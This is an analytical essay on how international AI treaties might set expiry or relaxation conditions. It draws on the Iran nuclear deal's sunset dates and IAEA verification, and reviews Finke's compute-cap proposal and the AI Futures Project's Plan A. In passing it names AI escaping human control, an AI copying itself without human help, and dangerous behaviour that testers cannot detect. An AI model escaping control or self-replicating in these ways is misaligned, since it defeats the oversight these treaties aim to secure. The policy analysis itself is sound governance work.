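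The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which includes the text of the agreement, sets separate terms for individual restrictions. The terms for the UN measures began on Adoption Day. Those for Iran's nuclear commitments began on Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*.

| Restriction or inspection measure | Term | Latest end |
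|---|---|---|
| UN limits on conventional arms sales | 5 years or the finding | 18 October 2020 |
| UN limits on missile technology; asset freeze | 8 years or the finding | 18 October 2023 |
| Remaining UN measures | 10 years | 18 October 2025 |
| Limits on enriched uranium | 15 years | 16 January 2031 |
| Surveillance of centrifuge parts | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |

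The finding could bring forward relief from sanctions and UN restrictions, but it could not bring forward the end of the limits on enriched uranium. Enrichment makes uranium usable as reactor fuel and, at much higher levels, in weapons. Iran had to stay at or below 3.67 per cent enrichment and keep its stockpile under 300 kg for fifteen years, even if the IAEA made the finding in the fourth year.

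The finding would have relaxed the rule on buying nuclear equipment without ending it. Suppliers would have had to give the Security Council ten working days' notice instead of getting its approval. An AI treaty could likewise let a favourable finding loosen the compute limit on outsiders while keeping the rest of the exclusive right in force until a later date.

### What the inspectors had to find

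The IAEA calls the finding its "broader conclusion". Its *Drawing safeguards conclusions* says inspectors must find no sign of diversion of declared nuclear material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, or undeclared material or activities. Inspectors need wider powers to search for undeclared activities, which a state grants by adopting an Additional Protocol to its safeguards agreement. If no protocol is in force, the IAEA can conclude only that the state's declared material has remained in peaceful use.

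The condition for Implementation Day was much easier to check. Inspectors could see whether Iran had taken the listed steps, and Iran, which wanted sanctions relief, took them within 90 days of Adoption Day. But inspectors cannot confirm that a country has no hidden plant. An alignment milestone has the same difficulty, because testers who find no dangerous behaviour still cannot rule it out.

States have been able to adopt the protocol since 1997, but many that have adopted it still lack the broader conclusion. For 2024, the IAEA drew that conclusion for 75 of the 137 states with a protocol in force, including Morocco for the first time, and was still checking 61 others for undeclared activities. These figures don't show how long states typically wait, since some protocols were new, such as Timor-Leste's, which took effect that year.

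Hibbs (2015), in *The Aim of IAEA Verification in Iran*, estimated that a state like Iran might need about six years to obtain the inspectors' finding if it cooperated fully, or less because the agency had already investigated Iran for twelve. FDD, a think tank critical of the agreement, thought in *Legitimizing Iran's Nuclear Program with a Broader Conclusion* (2016) that it was technically possible in under four years.

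The deal's wording created another obstacle. Iran promised to apply the protocol provisionally from Implementation Day, but to seek its ratification only on Transition Day. The IAEA describes the broader conclusion as one it draws for states whose protocol is in force. On a strict reading, the finding that could bring Transition Day forward therefore required ratification, which Iran didn't have to seek until Transition Day. Hibbs saw this as a possible roadblock, and wrote that the world powers were betting on sanctions relief, and the threat of losing it, to make Iran ratify.

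### What happened

The United States withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. It cited Iran's missile programme, support for proxies and regional policies, according to the encyclopedia article *History of the nuclear program of Iran*. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) recounts that Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 in response to the American withdrawal. By then Iran had applied the protocol for about five years, a year less than Hibbs thought the finding might take.

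Transition Day came on 18 October 2023, although the inspectors had not made their finding. The UN restrictions on missile technology and the asset freeze expired automatically. Governments had to act to lift American and European sanctions, but the United States had already left the agreement and the EU kept its remaining sanctions.

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which PBS describes as a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. That month the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear facilities. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Iran later readmitted inspectors to undamaged sites but not to damaged ones, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

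The European parties now had to decide whether to restore the old UN sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, any state still in the agreement could report a serious breach. The Security Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or they would return. A permanent member could therefore bring them back by vetoing that resolution.

This power, known as "snapback", would itself expire on 18 October 2025 unless the Council extended the deadline, according to Ynetnews' *The IAEA says Iran has breached its nuclear commitments*. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used it, and on 20 November the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA's board described the earlier UN resolutions as back in effect.

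Iran announced on 18 October that the agreement was over after ten years, according to the encyclopedia article *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. But Termination Day could take place only if the old sanctions had not already returned. A calendar date is normally easy to check, but this one came with a condition, and the two sides disagreed about what happened when it arrived.

Inspections then broke down further. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA (2026) that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency stopped its verification work in Iran after 28 February, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026). The EEAS reports that for 2025 the agency could draw no conclusion even about material Iran had previously declared at several of its facilities.

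### The argument over expiry dates

Critics objected that the limits would lapse whether or not Iran had shown that its programme was peaceful. The Congressional Research Service (2016) reports their fear that ending the arms restrictions after five years and the missile restrictions after eight would help Iran become a key regional power. FDD worried that a quick finding by inspectors would bring Transition Day forward when Iran was already close to being able to build a weapon. No finding could shorten the fifteen-year limits on enriched uranium, which partly addresses FDD's concern, but the arms and missile restrictions could have ended early.

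Snapback also weakens the critics' complaint, because if Iran broke the agreement, the other parties could restore the UN sanctions before they expired for good, as the Europeans did in 2025. But if Iran complied without ever satisfying the inspectors, the restrictions would still end on schedule.

Defenders of the dates thought no agreement was possible without them. Hibbs recalls that before the talks some officials wanted to make the finding a precondition for lifting the last sanctions. Others replied that Iran had so much to explain about its nuclear past that the IAEA could never make the finding, so insisting on it would ruin the chance of a deal. Iran feared that its adversaries, particularly Israel, would keep making allegations that the agency would have to investigate. Developers shut out by an exclusive right would similarly fear that the consortium could raise new safety doubts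 each time they answered the old ones.

Defenders also argued that inspections would outlast the limits. Monitoring of centrifuge parts would continue for five years after the limits on enriched uranium ended, and monitoring of uranium ore concentrate for ten. The Additional Protocol, if ratified, could last longer still. Iran also promised never to seek nuclear weapons.

Iran stopped applying the protocol almost ten years before the enrichment limits were due to end, but after the United States had abandoned the agreement. The case therefore does not show whether, if all the parties had kept their promises, the IAEA would have reached its finding by 2023 or how long the inspections would have lasted.

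### Who controlled the evidence

Iran could prevent the IAEA from making the finding, though it could not make the finding itself. Soon after Implementation Day, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned that the agency depended on Iranian cooperation to reach nuclear sites (Al-Monitor, 2016). The agreement set a 24-day limit for resolving disputes over access, as the GAO notes, but a time limit works only while the inspected state accepts the procedure.

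Iran had a reason to cooperate with inspectors as long as their finding would bring relief from sanctions. After the American withdrawal, it could expect much less from a favourable report, and reducing inspectors' access became a way to put pressure on the other parties. A consortium might never have a comparable reason, because the finding would end its monopoly. A treaty would have to give it one, such as a share in other developers' later earnings.

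The attacks of 2025 also destroyed or buried some of the evidence, so Iran's refusal was not the only obstacle. MIRI's draft allows attacks against states that pursue superintelligence. A similar attack on a consortium's laboratory might stop a dangerous project, but it could also destroy the models and records that a panel needed to decide whether the exclusive right should end.

### The earlier or the later of the two

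The Iran agreement would have worked very differently if its restrictions had ended only after both the fixed date had passed and the IAEA had made its finding. The table compares when the eight-year restrictions would end under the actual rule and this alternative, for several possible years of the finding.

| Year of the finding | End under the earlier-of rule | End under a later-of rule |
|---|---|---|
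| 2019 | 2019 | 2023 |
| 2022 | 2022 | 2023 |
| 2030 | 2023 | 2030 |
| Never | 2023 | Never |

Iran's case so far fits the last row. The restrictions were subject to an earlier-of rule, so the date took effect even though the condition had not been met. A later-of rule would have kept them in force in 2026, when no inspections were under way that could have led to the finding needed to end them. Iran might have refused to sign such an agreement, or left it sooner.

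The two rules also give Iran a reason to cooperate at different times. Under the earlier-of rule, a finding in 2019 would have ended the restrictions about four years early, and one in 2022 about a year early. After October 2023, a finding could no longer shorten them. Under a later-of rule, Iran would have gained nothing from a finding before that date, but afterwards a finding would have been the only lawful way to end the restrictions.

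A drafter's choice between an earlier-of rule and a later-of rule depends on whether it is worse for the exclusive right to end too early or too late. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the date in a treaty on AI comes before others can develop it safely, and an independent 10 per cent chance that the panel makes its finding too soon. Under an earlier-of rule, either mistake ends the right too early, so the chance of early expiry is 28 per cent. Under a later-of rule, the right ends too early only if both mistakes happen, and the chance of that is 2 per cent. But a later-of rule prolongs the right if either the date or the finding comes too late, and the finding may never come.

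The later-of rule has another weakness when applied to an exclusive right. It would have punished Iran for withholding evidence, because the restrictions would have lasted as long as Iran kept the inspectors out. But a consortium could keep its monopoly indefinitely by withholding evidence. Under an earlier-of rule, it would lose the right by the fixed date at the latest.

The Iran agreement contained a minor later-of rule that avoided this problem. The blog emptywheel (2016) quotes a paragraph that let Iran continue testing one group of centrifuges until 30 November 2015 or Implementation Day, whichever came later. Implementation Day came in mid-January, so Iran gained 47 days of testing. It could have gained more by delaying the steps it had promised, but that would also have delayed its relief from sanctions.

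A treaty with a later-of rule would have to give the consortium a similar reason not to delay. Ending the right as a penalty for refusing access would open frontier development to everyone before anyone had shown that it was safe. The treaty could instead suspend the consortium's training runs until inspectors had the access they needed, while the ban on other developers continued. Member states would need a way to enforce the suspension, such as the kill switches MacAskill proposes for the project's data centres.

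## Five years to write the exit conditions: Finke's proposal

The parties to the Iran agreement wrote both the dates and the condition at the start, and the inspectors never made the finding that the condition required. States negotiating over AI may not yet know what condition to write. Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, proposes that they limit AI development for five years and use that time to work out when to relax the limits. He presented the idea in July 2026 at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

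### The agreement he has in mind

Finke assumes that the NATO members and China agree to cap the compute used to train any one model. They would later raise the cap in steps. He calls a condition for raising the cap a "relaxation condition" and a condition for ending the whole agreement a "termination condition". AI would keep improving under the cap, though more slowly.

He also assumes that no signatory can switch off another's data centres, so a state that cheated would mainly suffer damage to its reputation. Some states with a modest ability to develop frontier AI might stay outside the agreement. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and he expects the gap to persist.

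Finke's boldest assumption is that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He cites a 2023 statement on AI risk signed by leading AI figures from the United States and China, though their signatures don't show what their governments think. He adds that states willing to negotiate such an agreement would probably share the fear.

### Four criteria

Finke judges each possible condition by four criteria:

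- **Accuracy:** states meet the condition only when they have dealt with the risks, even if someone tries to manipulate the result.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether states have met the condition, from evidence that all of them trust.
- **Sovereignty:** a state that changes its mind about AI has a plausible way out. Without one, it is more likely to break the agreement.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

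More accurate exit conditions are usually harder to verify, because progress in safety research is harder to observe than a date. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The order depends on his assumptions. The more governments fear AI, the less he expects them to care about the other three.

### How he grades seven conditions

The first four columns of grades below are Finke's. The last two columns convert them to scores, with 3 for high, 2 for medium and 1 for low. "Equal" adds the four scores. "Ranked" weights them by his order of importance, counting accuracy four times, sovereignty three times, verifiability twice and precedent once.

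| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent | Equal | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium | 8 | 19 |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High | 9 | 19 |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium | 7 | 17 |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low | 8 | 21 |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low | 7 | 18 |
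| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | 8 | 23 |
| Leave the condition for later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium | – | – |

A fixed date ranks first if all four criteria count equally, but progress in preparedness ranks first under Finke's priorities. If progress in preparedness were rated only medium for accuracy, its score under those priorities would fall to 19, the same as a fixed date's.

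The grades are one author's judgement, and some are debatable. Finke rates the precedent for having no relaxation condition as low in his text but medium in his table. He grades the absence of incidents high for verifiability, although he notes that it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm.

Finke uses "preparedness" to mean both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. In grading accuracy highly, he seems to assume that the condition is well written, and he calls measuring preparedness an open problem. States could ask a council of experts whether ending the agreement would make a catastrophe in the next 25 years substantially more likely. But a government might worry more than the experts about unemployment or be more cautious about human extinction.

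The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether researchers had solved a published list of problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. States could also ask for a capable model whose outputs researchers can fully explain in terms of the concepts it uses internally. Or they could require each signatory to submit a plan for job losses and other upheavals. It would be easy to check that a signatory had submitted a plan, but this would not show that the plan works.

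Counting incidents would be simpler. One database Finke cites recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious actors. But anyone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an incident on purpose, and a consortium protecting its monopoly would have that motive. A year with few incidents from today's models is also weak evidence that stronger ones are safe.

### His objections to a date

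Finke grades a fixed date low on accuracy partly because developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the remaining time preparing to expand, as Bostrom also warns. Governments might then have to tighten the limits to compensate, and tighter limits are harder to enforce.

He also expects lobbying to concentrate around the renewal vote, because interested parties would know when to apply pressure. An expert council would attract lobbyists too, but they could not be sure which of its meetings would be decisive.

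Finke still sees a use for a date as a stopgap while states develop something better, and he builds his own recommendation around one.

### How earlier treaties end

Finke examined eight cases, from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, and found no treaty that would end entirely once states met set criteria. Most of the provisions he found are for states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. The Iran agreement, which he doesn't cover, came closer, but a finding by inspectors could have ended only some of its restrictions.

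| Treaty | Duration, according to Finke | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years, then until two years after any party gave notice | Ended in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years initially | Still in force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
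| START (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Russia and the United States made new agreements after the Soviet collapse |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, with an extension of up to five | Extended for five years, then expired |

Finke gives two lengths for the Washington treaty, a minimum of about 14 years and, later, a "24-year period". The first is correct, since states signed the treaty in 1922 and it ended in 1936.

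The stated duration was a poor guide to how long these treaties lasted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty outlived its initial 25 years, while the United States left a treaty of unlimited duration after 30. New START shows how much an extension can depend on politics at the time. The United States and Russia extended it only days before it was due to expire, and Russia later suspended its participation, alleging American violations.

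Finke models his proposal on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states promised to study the damage to the ozone layer without limiting the chemicals that caused it. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, Finke would impose the limits first and set the conditions for relaxing them later. In his scheme, though, the later talks would decide when to end restrictions, and by then some states might prefer to keep them.

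### What he recommends

The cap on training compute would apply from the start and last five years. A new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, which would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. In his abstract, Finke says that states would found this organisation at the start of the period, but in his conclusion he says only that they would do so at some point during it. He wants to wait before writing the conditions partly so that the cap's effect on safety research can be studied, and founding the organisation late would leave it less time to do this.

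The parties would have to agree to the conditions, because Finke expects some governments to fear AI more than others. If they hadn't agreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

A state could withdraw earlier by giving four months' notice and citing extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a state outside the agreement that suddenly obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he thinks this notice period would let the signatories stay ahead. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements, so most require longer notice.

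If no outside state could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the "relative success" of the Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty is weak support, since by his own account several parties violated it in letter or spirit.

### If the parties cannot agree

Finke doesn't say what happens if the parties don't agree on the conditions, an extension or termination. He says the agreement should end after five years, so the cap would presumably lapse. In that case, a government that wanted to resume frontier development could end the restrictions by rejecting every proposal. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, the United States or China could use a veto to prolong the halt.

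NATO has 32 members, so with China the agreement would have 33 parties. If each party independently had a 98 per cent chance of accepting a given set of conditions, the chance that all 33 would accept would be only about 51 per cent. If only the United States and China had to accept, it would be 96 per cent. Finke suggests requiring the agreement of only some signatories if unanimity proves too difficult, but he does not say which ones.

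A drafter could also make the two-year extension automatic unless most parties voted against it. A government that benefited from the cap would then have less reason to compromise, but a failed negotiation would not immediately restart the race. Finke does not say whether the parties could extend more than once. The proposal also sets no deadline for meeting the conditions once the parties have accepted them, so the cap could continue indefinitely after a successful negotiation.

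The right to withdraw gives governments another way to apply pressure. A state that disliked the draft conditions could threaten to leave in four months, and other states might dispute whether its reasons were extraordinary. North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty caused such a dispute, and Finke reports that the United Nations does not regard the withdrawal as legitimate.

### Whether five years is short

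Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives the end of 2028 as his median date for AI that fully automates AI research, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who made a podcast episode with him in July. In November the AI Futures Project, the non-profit where he works, claimed in the headline of a blog update that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027.

If Finke's agreement began in January 2027, it would run until January 2032, three years after Kokotajlo's median date. The cap would probably delay the automation of AI research, but not necessarily by three years, since an unchanged cap restricts less each year. The organisation might still be drafting its conditions when AI became dangerous enough to need them. The parties would therefore need a way to lower the cap during the five years.

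Five years may also be too short for safety research. Kokotajlo doubts a few months would be enough to solve alignment, and thinks even a decade would probably be too little if only humans did the work. Writing the exit conditions is easier, but Intelsat's members took almost four years from their first conference to bring their definitive arrangements into force, and they already had working satellites to negotiate about.

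### If the agreement includes an exclusive project

Finke treats the creation of a global AI project as one possible reason to relax the limits, with everyone outside the project still subject to the original cap. His recommendation doesn't itself include an exclusive developer, so states would grant the exclusive right when they relaxed the agreement, and would still need to decide when it ended.

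Like MAGIC's proponents, Finke thinks a project without rivals could afford to be more careful. It is also easy to see whether such a project exists. But he doubts that many states would want to create such a powerful body. If the condition required a particular country to join, that country could keep the cap in force by staying out.

An exclusive project would also change who gains from a deadlock. Under a general cap, a government that wants its companies to build larger models gains if the agreement lapses. If the same government had a share in a profitable monopoly, it might prefer to extend the agreement. Deadlock would be less likely to end the restrictions too early, but the members might keep extending them after the danger had passed. Countries outside the project would have no vote on extensions unless the treaty gave them one.

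Four months' notice of withdrawal would be much too short for some members. A state leaving Finke's general agreement would start with models similar to everyone else's. But if the country that hosted the project left, it might keep the data centres and the most capable models in the world. Dividing the model weights among the members, as MacAskill suggests, would reduce this danger.

The conditions would also have to set separate limits for the project and for outsiders, because evidence that the project could train a larger model safely would not show that others could.

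Finke mentions another approach, in which states directly prohibit dangerous abilities, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without human help. He thinks an accurate prohibition might need no relaxation condition, since it would never restrict safe systems. However, nobody can yet specify such abilities in a way that developers could not evade.

### Plan A: a decade of slower development

The plan that Larsen described to Axios appeared in the same month as Finke's paper. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls it Plan A and recommends it through a story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Without a deal, in the story, it would have arrived in 2030. The six authors, who include Kokotajlo, put the chance of something like this happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

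In the story, the two countries declare their AI chips to each other and pause new training runs while they negotiate. They then let companies resume training in monitored data centres, under a ceiling on AI capabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the project, explains that both governments would raise the ceiling by the same amount at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as able as the best human experts and use them to work on alignment. Superintelligence would follow once people were very certain AI was aligned.

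The year 2040 is therefore an estimate, and a drafter who put it into a treaty as a deadline would turn it into a fixed term. Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the plan, advised removing the dates because readers would focus on 2040 and miss the details. Zvi Mowshowitz reports this advice in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* and replies that a story of this kind needs dates.

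#### How governments would decide to proceed

Plan A says much more than Finke about what AI developers should do at each stage, but much less about who decides when to move to the next. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, quotes an episode set in 2031. A Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is safe and American ones do not, so the two presidents argue, bargain and threaten each other until they agree to ban the method. In general, practices are banned when a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers them unsafe.

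The essay objects that states sign agreements partly to avoid settling each dispute by force. Plan A would also let each country destroy much of the other's computing power, but a country that did so would lose its own. A government would want to know how to resolve a disagreement before anyone went that far. The essay compares this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show that missiles are coming, whereas a warning about AI would come from experts who often disagree.

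One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one. He thinks even case-by-case bargaining would be better than the current situation, because governments could see one another's research. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly without trusting each other.

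Finke's organisation could supply some of the missing procedure by proposing conditions for each rise in the ceiling. But it would have to work much faster than he envisages, because a dispute like the one in 2031 could not be left until a vote at the end of five years.

#### Why the authors want to finish within a decade or two

Plan A does not simply propose the longest possible slowdown, because it treats any deal as unlikely to last. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a Plan A co-author, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, the chance would be about 29 per cent over five years and 75 per cent over twenty. On that estimate, a ban as long as the one in *A Narrow Path* would probably fail before its term ended.

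A late collapse of the deal could be worse than an early one. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 under Plan A, and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then failed, developers could race much faster than they could before the deal. The paper proposes building new Chinese data centres in Canada and new American ones in Mongolia, where each owner would destroy its own machines rather than let its rival seize them.

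The authors also prefer their plan to a complete shutdown, which they call Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes their view that the best version of a shutdown would stop progress, give the world several years to plan, and then resume. Finke's proposal follows much the same sequence, except that his compute cap would slow AI progress during the planning years instead of stopping it. The authors fear that even a well-run shutdown could collapse within a decade or so.

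How states use the time matters as well as how much they have. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that five years of research on the right kind of AI, with help from capable AI systems, could reduce the risk more than ten years without them. Its author gives these chances of a "great future":

| Policy | Chance of a "great future" |
|---|---|
| Ten years of Plan A, well executed | 95% |
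| Ten years of strict compute caps, with no exceptions for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

These are one advocate's guesses about his own plan. Kokotajlo is more pessimistic and sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if states adopt Plan A. Still, the middle row is a warning for Finke's agreement, which would also rely on a compute cap. To do better, states would need to let safety researchers exceed the cap.

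#### Openness and monopoly

Plan A would not give anyone an exclusive right. Kokotajlo thinks a monopoly on AI would be terrible and wants companies to publish all their research except the model weights, so that others can catch up. With no research secrets to protect, a leading developer would have less to gain from prolonging the restrictions.

States could impose the same openness on a consortium. Outsiders would then learn its safety methods before its right ended, and could check its claims that nobody else was ready. But a secret project could learn from the publications too. The same author of Plan A estimates what would happen under three levels of secrecy:

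| What developers disclose | Progress in AI that a secret project could use | Safety-relevant information the public would get |
|---|---|---|
| All training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Reports from auditors, with secrets removed | 24% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

If these rough estimates are right, a consortium that published almost nothing would make its ban much easier to enforce, but would leave outsiders with no evidence for deciding when to lift it.
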